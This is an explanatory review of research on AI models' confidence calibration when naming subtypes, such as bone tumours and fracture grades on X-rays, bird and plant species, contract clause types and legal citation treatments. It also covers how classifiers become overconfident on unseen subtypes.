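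Better accuracy doesn't necessarily fix this. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions about brain MRI scans. The most accurate, Gemma-4-12B, got 67% right, but its average confidence when wrong was 97%, the highest of the six. The questions included the type of scan and the side of a lesion, so the results are only indirect evidence about subtypes on X-rays.

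### Confidence in the name of a bone tumour

Arun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested three public systems on 257 X-rays from the teaching website Radiopaedia, of which 81 were normal and 176 showed one of seven types of bone tumour. The systems were ChatGPT 5.3 and two versions of a tool called X-ray Interpreter, one built on GPT-4.1 and one on Gemini. A single prompt asked whether the image was abnormal and whether it suggested a tumour, then asked for the most likely diagnosis, the top three diagnoses, and the model's confidence in its first choice. The model therefore rated its confidence in the type after answering whether the image suggested a tumour.

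The study reports how often each system detected a tumour and how often it named the tumour correctly. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough accuracy for naming tumours the system had detected. The paper doesn't give this overall figure, so the rows marked "calculated" below are derived from its results.

| | ChatGPT 5.3 | GPT-4.1 tool | Gemini tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detected, headline figure | 75.2% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
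| Diagnosis right, headline figure | 52.6% | 36.2% | 56.1% |
| Right once detected, from headline figures (calculated) | 70% | 52% | 60% |
| Right once detected, from counts by tumour (calculated) | 83 of 135 (61%) | 52 of 121 (43%) | 90 of 169 (53%) |
| Mean confidence when the system saw a tumour | 83.5% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, using the counts (calculated) | 22 points | 41 points | 34 points |

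There are two calculated accuracies because the paper's totals don't match its results for each tumour. Converted to numbers of images, those results give ChatGPT 83 correct diagnoses out of 176, or 47%, rather than 52.6%. The counts are safer to use because they cover only images that show a tumour. Even by the more favourable headline figures, confidence is 14 to 32 percentage points above accuracy.

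All three systems were therefore overconfident about the type of tumour after correctly detecting one. With 121 to 169 images per system, chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large, although the images are not fully independent because some came from the same patient. If the systems also lowered their stated confidence to allow for the possibility of no tumour, the true gaps are wider.

The systems were somewhat less confident when they had a tumour to name. When they saw no tumour, their confidence averaged 91.5% for ChatGPT, 96.0% for the GPT-4.1 tool and 92.5% for the Gemini tool, which is 5 to 12 points higher than when they saw one. Arun and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence about missed tumours, but most images in which the systems saw no tumour were in fact normal. The Gemini tool's confidence was only 5 points lower when it saw a tumour, although its accuracy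 was much lower. It was right about 91% of the time when it saw no tumour, but when it saw one, it named the right kind only about 50% of the time, counting as errors the ten or so normal images in which it wrongly saw a tumour.

Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, gave the worst results. The Gemini tool detected a tumour in 28 of the 29 images but named Ewing sarcoma in only 3. The GPT-4.1 tool detected a tumour in 17 and ChatGPT in 9, but neither named Ewing sarcoma in any of them. The paper lists Ewing sarcoma among the tumours for which the GPT-4.1 tool was more confident when wrong than when right, but that comparison isn't possible because the tool made no correct Ewing diagnoses.

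The lists of three diagnoses contained information that the first choice left out. The Gemini tool included Ewing sarcoma in its top three for 11 of the 29 images. For simple bone cysts, its first choice was right in 5 of 15 images, but its list included the right answer in 14. The whole list shows a reader that other diagnoses are possible, which a single confidence of nearly 90% obscures.

### Types that models usually get right

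High confidence is sometimes justified. Osteochondroma is a benign outgrowth of bone with a characteristic shape, and ChatGPT identified it correctly in 22 of the 24 cases in these images where it detected a tumour (92%). The Gemini tool scored 68%, but the GPT-4.1 tool scored only 35%. The GPT-4.1 tool did best on osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, with 24 of 27 right. It may have named osteosarcoma often, since it got no Ewing sarcomas and only one chondrosarcoma right. Arun and colleagues also warn that these public images may have been in the models' training data, and that confirmed teaching cases tend to be clearer than those in a clinic.

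In *Artificial intelligence meets pediatric orthopedics*, Kalafat, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) showed three models X-rays of 150 children with a break just above the elbow and 150 without, and asked about each child on three different days. A model that reported a fracture then had to give its Gartland type, a grade from I to III for how far the broken ends have moved apart. Gemini 2.0 got the type right in 279 of the 308 answers in which it correctly detected a fracture (91%), and Claude 3.5 in 220 of 264 (83%). Always answering "type III" would have scored about 65%, so both models recognised some differences between types.

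That study's results call for caution because its prompt included textbook descriptions of the types, which an ordinary user might not provide, and because some of its numbers are wrong. The paper reports 59 correct type III answers from ChatGPT-4o among 57 detected fractures. It also reports that the models correctly identified only about a third of the normal elbows, but its counts of correct answers per child give about two thirds. A table seems to have swapped the two kinds of result. Kalafat and colleagues did not record confidence, so high accuracy on Gartland types does not show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong.

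A forensic study appears to give even stronger counter-evidence. In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 X-rays covering six types of long bone. Half the X-rays showed a fracture. For a full match, a model had to give both the shape of the break and whether it was displaced. When ChatGPT and Gemini found a fracture in the ulna (a forearm bone), thighbone or shinbone, 83–100% of their answers were full matches.

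Those rates can't cover all the fractures that the models found. The study had 25 fractures per bone, and models typically got between 0% and 24% of them fully right, which is at most 6. Gemini made only 9 errors in deciding whether 50 thighbones were broken, so it must have found at least 16 of the 25 fractures. If it had described 83% of those correctly, it would have got about 13 fully right, more than twice the 6 that the overall rate allows. ChatGPT found more thighbone fractures, so its mismatch would be larger. The most likely explanation is that the high rates cover only a few fractures (83.3% could be 5 out of 6), perhaps those for which a model filled in every field.

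Aydogan and colleagues did not record confidence either, but they asked every question again a month later. They compared each model's two sets of fracture decisions using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.62 for ChatGPT, 0.45 for Gemini and 0.13 for Claude. Repeating a question can reveal that an answer is unreliable even when a single reply sounds confident.

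*Leveraging Large Language Models for Accurate AO Fracture Classification* (Mergen, Spitzl and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on written CT reports instead of images. The models had to give a code such as 11A, which names the bone, the part of the bone and the type of fracture. Doctors made up the 292 reports, which described 310 fractures. The models got the bone right in 90–99% of cases, the part in 81–96% and the type in 71–77%. These models, which included ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but Llama 3.3's accuracy fell in the same way on 141 real reports, from 99% for the bone to 94% for the part and 73% for the type.

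A code can be correct only if the part of the bone is correct, so dividing the accuracy for whole codes by the accuracy for the part gives the minimum share of correctly located fractures whose type was also right. That minimum was between 73% and 79%, depending on the model. The three types were about equally common, so guessing would have been right around a third of the time. The models were clearly much better than chance at identifying fracture types, but they still made some mistakes that the limits of an X-ray can't explain. The type letter is also easier to predict than the grades in the hip-fracture test, which subdivide type A. The study did not ask the models how sure they were.

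### Newer models and dedicated classifiers

More recent chatbots still have trouble with confidence in radiology. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tested 16 models on 200 cases in its RadLE 2.0 benchmark. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know" for zero points. A confident answer earned full points if it was right and lost as many if it was wrong. Human radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists, but it did not have the highest score when confidence was included. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The benchmark scores whole diagnoses, so it doesn't separate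 a wrong subtype from a wrong category.

Classifiers trained on labelled X-rays for a single task can be much better calibrated. *A lightweight region of interest-level adjudication framework with hard-negative mining* describes a detector for children's fractures. Its expected calibration error fell from 8.1 to 3.1 points, mainly because a second model checked the first one's scores, but this result covers only detection.

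*Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (Farazi and Bithi, 2026) presents a classifier that uses a small label tree. It estimates the probability of a new fracture, then the probability that such a fracture is near one end of the bone or the other, and multiplies the two. The second probability is the kind of conditional confidence needed here, although it concerns location, not type. With patient details such as age and bone type added, the classifier was right on 63% of images, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 6.0 points. A matching version without the tree had almost the same ECE. These figures pool all four possible answers, including "no fracture" and "old fracture", so the conditional confidence could still be badly calibrated.

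A model can be accurate overall and still grade some types of fracture poorly. *Garden classification of femoral neck fracture using deep-learning algorithm* reports accuracies of 85–88% on outside data for a model that classifies fractures in the neck of the thighbone. The model first separates displaced from undisplaced fractures, then divides the displaced ones into types III and IV. It misclassified many type III fractures as type IV.

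The most direct evidence on uncertainty about fracture types comes from *FRAC-MAS* (Iyer, Bhathawala and colleagues, 2026). Its system sorts X-rays into seven fracture types and a healthy class. It returns a set of every label whose probability passes a threshold, rather than a single answer. Using a method called conformal prediction, the researchers chose the threshold on separate images so that the set should include the true label about 90% of the time. A set of two fracture types indicates uncertainty about the type, but not about whether there is a fracture.

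In practice the system seldom listed more than one label. Its sets averaged 1.08 labels across 112 test images and included the true label 92% of the time, which meets the target. But the errors were concentrated in oblique and transverse fractures, which look alike but cross the bone at different angles. The sets included the true label for only 14 of 17 oblique fractures and 12 of 17 transverse ones. The system's first choice was also right for 12 of the 17 transverse fractures, so listing extra labels did not help there.

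These rates are imprecise because there are only 17 images of each type. The paper also reports lower coverage for a 95% target than for the 90% one, the reverse of what the method should produce. Still, a system can have good coverage overall and poor coverage of the hardest types, because the method's guarantee applies to the average over all images. It can meet its 90% target by being nearly always right about healthy bones and distinctive fractures while remaining overconfident about the types it confuses.

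## What do tests on species and legal clauses show?

Photographs of animals and plants allow far larger tests than X-rays do, and biologists have arranged the labels in a tree, from kingdom down to species. Tests on legal text are smaller, and lawyers have not agreed on a single tree. In both fields, researchers usually record whether a model names the subtype correctly, but not how confident it is.

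### From class to species

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, wrote 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 datasets. Some of the questions ask about the same picture at several ranks, and the wrong options get closer to the right one as the rank narrows. A question about the class may set birds against insects, while a question about the species may set a black-footed albatross against a Laysan albatross. InternVL3, an open model, gave these shares of right answers on photographs of 200 bird species:

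| Rank | Choosing from a list | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Genus | 88.1% | 85.7% |
| Species | 60.2% | 61.9% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly higher ones, such as 90.8% for choosing the genus. "Genus" is also used loosely, since one example contrasts albatrosses with gulls, and albatrosses are a family, not a genus.

Random guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions right. A model that knew the answer to 24% of the species questions and guessed the rest would score about 62%, as InternVL3 did. For the genus, the same calculation gives 71%. Accuracy also fell as the questions approached the species level in the other models that Yu and colleagues tested this way, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

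Because the options in a species question all belong to one genus, species accuracy is close to accuracy conditional on getting the genus right. But the options also reveal the genus, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have identified it unaided.

Yu and colleagues scored only whether answers were right or wrong, so the lower accuracy on species doesn't show that calibration was worse. InternVL3 would have been calibrated at both ranks if it had given its genus answers 88% confidence and its species answers 60%, but badly overconfident about species if it had given every answer 95%.

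One of their experiments suggests that species answers can rest on weak visual evidence. Misleading text in the prompt cut Qwen2.5-VL's true-or-false accuracy on birds from 71.5% to 28.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while the strongest blurring of the pictures cut it only to 65.6%. The prompt affected the answers more than the picture did, much as prompts that named the wrong side misled the models in the hip-fracture test.

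### Specialised recognisers do better

The photographs often do show the subtype. On the same bird dataset, a vision-language model that was trained on the species and answered in words got 85.6% right, while a model designed for this kind of recognition got 93.1%. For aircraft variants, the figures were 66.2% and 95.4%.

Part of the gap arises because models have trouble matching names to what they see. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which only weighs and adds up its inputs, on LLaVA's image features, the numbers the model computes from an image. On overhead pictures of aircraft, this classifier identified 94.8% of the types, while LLaVA itself, choosing from a list, identified 60.3%. The features separated the types well, but LLaVA often failed to attach the right names to them. Training can teach a model the names. On birds, LLaVA's written answers after training were 85.6%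 correct, compared with 79.8% for a linear classifier on its features.

Published comparisons disagree on whether general models perform worse than specialised ones. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in how the tests pose the question.

### How much the options matter

The effect of the question format can be enormous. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, built about a million four-option questions from six label trees. For the wrong options they took the three labels at the same level that another model, SigLIP, rated as most similar to the image. The supplement to *The LLM Bottleneck* also reports results with random wrong options and with no options at all. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named this share of species correctly:

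| | Random options | Similar options | No options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 97.2% | 65.5% | 22.0% |
| Plants (4,271 species) | 93.8% | 41.6% | 3.9% |

If the model gave every plant species 60% confidence, its confidence would be 34 points too low with random answer options, 18 points too high with similar ones and 56 points too high with none. People who photograph a plant and ask what it is don't supply options, so calibration results from a multiple-choice test may not carry over to ordinary use. To compare confidence at the genus and species ranks fairly, a test would also need equally hard options at both.

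The similar options do not always share a genus. One sample question lists three albatrosses and a jaeger, a different kind of seabird. Some wrong answers in this test are therefore wrong about the category.

### Right species, wrong family

Models usually do better at the broader ranks. On plants, GPT-4o got 63.0% of the species right and averaged about 83% over the five ranks above species. But Tan and colleagues found that it was right at every rank for only 35.5% of the plants. So for 44% of the plants whose species it named correctly, it got at least one broader rank wrong. For birds, whose classification has fewer ranks, the share was 6%. In one published example, a model recognised an anemone fish but classed it as an invertebrate.

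This weakens the argument that asking a model for a broad label is safer than asking for a specific one. A broad label is safer when a classifier computes it by adding up the probabilities of the narrower labels, but not necessarily when a vision-language model answers a separate question at each rank. Someone who wants the family may do better to ask for the species and look up its family, which will be right even if the model picks the wrong species within that family.

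A model's confidence in two contradictory answers should also total no more than 100%. "Anemone fish" and "invertebrate" can't both be right, so a model that gives each more than 50% is overconfident in at least one.

BioCLIP2, a model specialised in organisms, is an extreme case of the mismatch. It scores how well a picture matches the text of each label. It identified 95.3% of the plant species correctly, against 63.0% for GPT-4o, but was right at every rank for only 37.9% of the plants. It averaged about 82% over the broader ranks, so it was better at identifying the species than the categories above it.

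### Is the language model the weak point?

A vision-language model has an image encoder that turns the picture into numbers, a connector that translates those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Tan and colleagues tried to find out which part causes the inconsistent answers.

They first changed the prompt by naming the rank they wanted, asking for step-by-step reasoning and, for the birds, including the whole tree, but none of this helped much. They then trained linear classifiers on the image information inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B at three points: after the encoder, after the connector, and at the last layer of the language model. At all three, the classifiers beat the model's own answers on both species and whole paths through the tree, so the visual information was still present at the last layer.

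Next they replaced the picture with the name of the species and asked for its broader ranks. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for 64% of the birds and 64% of the plants, and the one inside LLaVA-OneVision-7B for 33% and 28%. The original language models did no better, so training on images had not damaged this knowledge. Yet linear classifiers trained on the language model's internal activity recovered the paths almost perfectly from the species name alone. The model therefore contains the taxonomy in some form but often fails to use it when it answers.

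Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about plants. The share of correct plant paths rose by 20.7 points in the text test and 11.7 points with pictures. They take the larger gain in text as further evidence that the language model is the bottleneck. But on birds, the gains were almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.4 points.

These experiments explain errors about families better than errors about species, because the text test tells the model the species. Even for families, the explanation is partial. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the full taxonomic path right for 64% of plants when told the species, but for only 42% of the plants whose species it had recognised in a picture. For animals, GPT-4o's figures were 97% and 67%. GPT-4o can clearly place animals in the taxonomy from text, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusion to open models.

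The image encoder matters more for choosing the fine label itself. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) swapped parts of the model LLaVA-1.5 and retrained it. A better language model raised accuracy on fine labels by 7.5 points and scores on general image questions by about as much. A better encoder added 4.5 points on fine labels but only 1.2 on general questions, provided the model had first trained on image captions. The encoder's effect was therefore smaller than the language model's but more specific to subtypes. The models were small and are now old, so the gains may differ in size for current ones.

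None of these three studies of vision-language models recorded the models' confidence. Futami and colleagues did test calibration on species photographs, but they gave no separate figures for genus and species.

### Contract clauses that resemble one another

Lawyers who review a contract have to find certain clauses and say what type each one is. *CUAD* (2021) is a dataset for this task, with 510 commercial contracts and 13,101 labelled clauses of 41 types. Three of the types restrict competition, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, list the questions that define them. In short:

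- A non-compete clause restricts a party's ability to compete with the other party, or to operate in a certain place, business or technology.
- An exclusivity clause commits a party to deal only with the other, for example by banning sales to third parties.
- A clause on soliciting customers stops a party from contracting with or approaching the other party's customers or partners.

The sentence "The distributor shall not sell competing products in Texas" reads like a non-compete because it bars a line of business in one place, and like exclusivity because it keeps the distributor from working with rival suppliers. CUAD has a separate question for each type, so one sentence can count as both.

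Unlike the fracture grades, the clause types overlap, so their probabilities can't be added up to get the probability of the category. A model could reasonably give this sentence a 70% probability of being non-compete and 60% of being exclusivity. Anyone who wants the conditional confidence has to ask for the category's probability separately.

Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on 4,128 questions about 102 of the contracts. The models had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer that there were none. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clauses that are right with the share of relevant clauses found; a perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 mini had the best overall score, 0.644. It scored around 0.9 or higher on the governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero on uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property.

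In CUAD, uncapped liability is closely related to another clause type, the cap on liability. The scores don't show whether the model recognised a paragraph about liability but mistook its type, because an answer also failed if it left out part of the labelled text, and the study didn't measure how often a model confused one type with another.

Some open models wrongly answered "no related clause" in up to 31% of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that low confidence may be a cause, but they didn't measure it. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's readiness to abstain also depends on its confidence threshold.

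Other tests avoid the hard comparisons. *LegalBench* (2023) turned 38 of the CUAD types into yes-or-no questions. In each set, half of the clauses belong to the type and half are drawn at random from other types. If all types were equally common, only about one in twenty of the wrong clauses in the non-compete set would be about exclusivity or soliciting customers. A high score there would be like Qwen's 94% on plants with random options. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tests newer models such as GPT-5.2 on CUAD, but groups the types by the kind of error likely to occur, such as a wrong number or date. One group holds 27 of the 41 types, so these groups are a poor substitute for legal categories.

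In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted subtle errors in more than 7,500 contracts. Each error contradicts either the law or another part of the contract, and each belongs to one of five finer kinds, such as an omission or an ambiguity. They asked four models whether a contract contained an error, whether the error contradicted the law or the contract itself, and where and why the contract was wrong. The models often missed subtle errors and had even more trouble justifying their answers in legal terms. The researchers didn't ask which of the five finer kinds an error was, so the results don't show whether the models could identify the subtype.

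### How a court treated an earlier case

Precedent gives a clearer comparison between broad and fine labels. When a court cites an earlier decision, it may overrule it, criticise it, or distinguish it, which means finding that it doesn't apply to the new facts. Lawyers need to know which, because a precedent that a court has overruled is no longer good law. Demir and Canbaz (2025), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested four models on 239 such citations, using five broad categories and a finer scheme that divides most of them. An answer counted as right if it matched any label that the expert annotator had accepted. Without examples in the prompt, the models scored as follows:

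| | Broad scheme | Fine scheme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1% | 64.6% | 14 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.0% | 67.7% | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 66.4% | 4 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.5% | 53.6% | 16 points |
| Always the commonest label (calculated) | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

The two best scores, 79.1% and 67.7%, come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far any one model's accuracy drops. With 239 cases, each score is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points either way, which is more than the gap between the top two models on either scheme.

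The last row matters more. More than half of the citations distinguish the earlier case, so a program that always gave that answer would do fairly well, and the best models beat it by only 12 to 14 points. On the fine scheme, GPT-5-mini found 4 of the 36 citations labelled "criticized by" and none of the 9 labelled "questioned by". Some of those errors may be harmless, since Demir and Canbaz note that the difference between criticising and questioning a case can be marginal in practice.

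They also placed the broad categories on a five-step scale of severity, from a neutral citation to an invalidated precedent, and measured how many steps each answer was off. GPT-5-mini was off by an average of 0.53 steps when it chose the broad category directly, and 0.43 when it chose a fine label that the researchers then converted to its category. Both Gemini models also did better with fine labels, while Qwen3 did worse. This resembles the plant results, where asking for the broad label was not always safer. But GPT-5-mini's results on the fine scheme leave out the ten neutral citations, and that alone could explain much of its improvement.

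The omission also rules out dividing 67.7% by 76.0% to estimate how often the model got the fine label right when it had the right category. Demir and Canbaz asked the models for their reasoning and a supporting quotation, but did not record how confident the models were.

### Confidence in legal answers

Few legal studies measure confidence, and those that do provide very little evidence about subtypes. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) estimated the ECE of several older models on questions about American case law. Every model was overconfident, and calibration was worse on complex tasks, such as judging whether two decisions agree. Stated confidence also performed worst on law in the comparison of subjects by Del and colleagues. Both results concern whole answers to legal questions, so neither shows what happens when a model has the category right.

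*PEDANTIC* (2025) comes closest to testing confidence in the subtype. It uses patent claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. An examiner can reject a claim as indefinite if its wording is unclear. The models had to decide whether a claim was indefinite, which is like naming a category, and cite the reasons, which is like naming subtypes. They also gave a confidence score for each reason, which the study compared with another language model's rating of the reason's correctness.

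However, its conclusion that the models were poorly calibrated is based on the yes-or-no decision about whether a claim is indefinite. The larger model's scores were so unhelpful that no threshold brought the share of claims it called indefinite close to half. A test of subtype confidence would have to check a model's confidence in the reasons, using only the claims it rightly called indefinite.

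A legal classifier with good calibration overall could still be poorly calibrated on some types of clause. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested classifiers on requests to a digital assistant, sorted into broad scenarios and narrower intentions. After temperature scaling, one classifier had an ECE of 4.5 points on all Portuguese requests but 31.2 points on those about dates and times. Chance probably explains some of the difference, because some scenarios in the study had as few as 30 requests.

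Clause types would raise the same difficulty, because the CUAD test set has an average of about 30 contracts per clause type, roughly the number of A3 fractures in the hip-fracture test. Even if researchers added confidence scores to the existing test, they could detect only very large calibration errors for a single type.

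## What happens to confidence when the subtype was never in the training data?

A classifier trained on a hundred dog breeds will eventually be given a dog of another breed. "Dog" is still the right category, but none of the breed names in its training data is right. If the classifier also makes more category mistakes on unfamiliar breeds, its confidence in "dog" should fall too.

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested whether an unfamiliar subtype lowers an image classifier's confidence as much as it lowers its accuracy. They trained classifiers to name categories using only some of each category's subtypes, then tested them on the others. For example, a classifier might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then have to classify a ship. The classifiers give only category labels, so accuracy and confidence here refer to the category,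 and the study doesn't measure how well a model names subtypes.

### Accuracy falls much further than confidence

The largest test, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad categories such as "dog" and "fungus", with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held out. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 have two familiar and two unseen subtypes per category. The iNaturalist test uses 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species in training and as many held out. ResNet-50, a standard image network, gave these results, with familiar subtypes before each arrow and unseen ones after it:

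| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 points |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 points |
| iNaturalist | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 points |

On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by only 11, so a nearly calibrated model became badly overconfident. The unseen ImageNet-25 subtypes come from a different part of the ImageNet collection, which might explain some of the drop. But Living-17 and Nonliving-26 take their seen and unseen subtypes from the same thousand classes, and their expected calibration error (ECE) rose even more.

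Su and colleagues repeated the test with four other networks and added CIFAR-100, a set of small images. ECE rose in all 22 combinations of network and dataset, by 5 to 28 points. Newer designs did no better. On ImageNet-25, ECE rose by 19.3 points for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and by 21.3 points for the much newer ConvNeXt-T.

Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. ResNet-50's failure-detection AUROC on ImageNet-25 fell from 0.93 to 0.78. This is still well above chance, so low confidence still helps predict errors on unseen subtypes, but a system that abstains below a fixed threshold would let through many more errors.

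### Damaged images lower confidence more

Models often become overconfident when test images differ from training images, so the result might have little to do with subtypes. To check this, Su and colleagues damaged images of the familiar subtypes in 15 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, they estimated the severity that would lower ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, then compared the loss of confidence at that severity with the loss on the unseen subtypes. They left out any kind of damage that was always too mild or too severe to match.

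Averaged over the four datasets, damage lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. Damage lowered it more on every dataset. The difference is least certain on iNaturalist, where only 3 of the 15 kinds of damage could match the small loss of accuracy.

Damaged images made the model overconfident too, but to a lesser degree. When damaged images and new subtypes reduced accuracy equally, by about 28 points on average, confidence fell more than half as much as accuracy on the damaged images, but only about a third as much on clear images of new subtypes. These classifiers are therefore more overconfident about a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal than about a blurred photograph of a familiar one, even when they make equally many mistakes on both.

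### Why temperature scaling helps only partly

Su and colleagues tried to repair the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective. If $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$ and $T$ is the constant that divides every score, the label's probability becomes:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

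A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images the model didn't train on.

Su and colleagues chose $T$ using new images of the familiar subtypes, since a developer has no labelled images of subtypes that nobody anticipated. ResNet-50's ECE changed as follows:

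| | Familiar subtypes | Unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 → 1.4 points | 21.7 → 17.8 points |
| Living-17 | 4.5 → 2.2 points | 27.6 → 19.6 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 → 1.6 points | 26.5 → 18.7 points |
| iNaturalist | 10.3 → 1.4 points | 19.3 → 8.3 points |

Temperature scaling worked best on iNaturalist, where the model was already overconfident about familiar species. On ImageNet-25, the model was almost calibrated on familiar subtypes, so the best temperature was only 1.2 and had little effect.

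Unseen subtypes needed a temperature of about 2 to 3. Suppose two categories have raw scores that differ by 3. The higher one gets a probability of 0.95 with no scaling, 0.92 at a temperature of 1.2 and 0.77 at 2.5. It may be that 0.92 is about right for a familiar subtype and 0.77 for a new one. But the scores are the same for both, so a single temperature can't give both probabilities.

Su and colleagues confirmed this by fitting the temperature to the unseen subtypes themselves, which no real system could do. ECE on those subtypes fell to between 2 and 5 points, but ECE on familiar subtypes rose to about 10. Vector scaling, a more flexible method that adjusts each category separately, did slightly better than temperature scaling on unseen ImageNet-25 subtypes and worse on the other three datasets, perhaps because it fitted the familiar subtypes too closely.

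### Why novelty scores miss new subtypes

A system could use a higher temperature for new subtypes if it could detect them. Su and colleagues tried three standard scores for detecting them. The first is the model's highest probability. The second, the energy score, combines the model's raw outputs before the softmax. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest known class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary.

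The novelty AUROC is the chance that a score rates a random image of an unseen subtype as more novel than a random image of a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ImageNet-25, it was 0.72 for the highest probability, 0.71 for the energy score and 0.45 for the Mahalanobis distance. On iNaturalist, it was only 0.56 for both the highest probability and the energy score.

Even 0.72 is of little practical use. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the highest probability detected only 12–16% of unseen subtypes on the three ImageNet-based tests, and 6% on iNaturalist. The Mahalanobis result is more surprising. By that measure, the new subtypes were slightly closer to the known classes than the familiar subtypes were, although an unfamiliar animal might be expected to have unusual features even if the model classifies it confidently.

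### Does training on categories merge the subtypes?

Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on categories merges their subtypes in its features. Training rewards it for separating dogs from birds but not one breed from another. If all dogs end up with similar features, a new breed may get them too, and the network will have no sign that the breed is new.

However, the merging is not complete. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, combined the ten classes of a small image dataset into five pairs, such as "aeroplane or dog", and trained a network using only the pair labels. Its features formed five tight clusters, each containing two smaller ones. The researchers recovered the original ten classes with about 93% accuracy by grouping the features automatically. The network had trained on images of all ten classes, though, and an aeroplane differs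 from a dog far more than one dog breed differs from another.

One of Su and colleagues' controls counts against merging as the main cause. They first trained networks to name the familiar subtypes, then froze the features and trained only a final layer to name the categories. This encourages features that keep subtypes apart, yet the overconfidence remained. The calibration gap, meaning the ECE on unseen subtypes minus the ECE on familiar ones, went from 23.1 to 22.7 points for ResNet-50 on Living-17. It changed by less than 6 points in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. These datasets had only two or three familiar subtypes per category, so the control doesn't show what effect subtype labels would have with more.

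There is stronger evidence that the variety of subtypes in training matters. On ImageNet-25, the model tended to be less overconfident on unseen subtypes when it had trained on more subtypes of the same category (rank correlation −0.82). It learned "dog" from 117 subtypes, and its accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on new ones, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.2 points. It learned "big cat" from three, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, with an ECE of 80.6 points. The model may have labeled many of the new big cats "cat", which is a separate category in this test.

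Categories with more subtypes might just be easier, or have more training images. Su and colleagues therefore trained new networks with one to four subtypes per category and kept the number of images per category the same:

| Subtypes per category | Accuracy on unseen subtypes | ECE on unseen subtypes | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 32.5 points | 30.6 points |
| 2 | 35.9% | 32.2 points | 28.9 points |
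| 3 | 44.4% | 27.8 points | 23.8 points |
| 4 | 45.8% | 25.8 points | 22.6 points |

More variety clearly reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, probably because the model made fewer mistakes rather than because it became more cautious. In the main results, ECE was close to average confidence minus accuracy. If that also holds here, average confidence on unseen subtypes rose from about 59% to about 72% as accuracy rose from 26% to 46%.

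Pretraining made confidence more responsive to unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's thousand specific classes and trained a final layer on the 25 categories. The calibration gap fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Accuracy dropped about as much as before on unseen subtypes, but confidence dropped by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. The Mahalanobis distance became a usable novelty signal, with an AUROC of 0.75. The difference between unseen subtypes and damaged images also nearly disappeared, with confidence falling by 0.52 and 0.56 points respectively for each point of accuracy lost.

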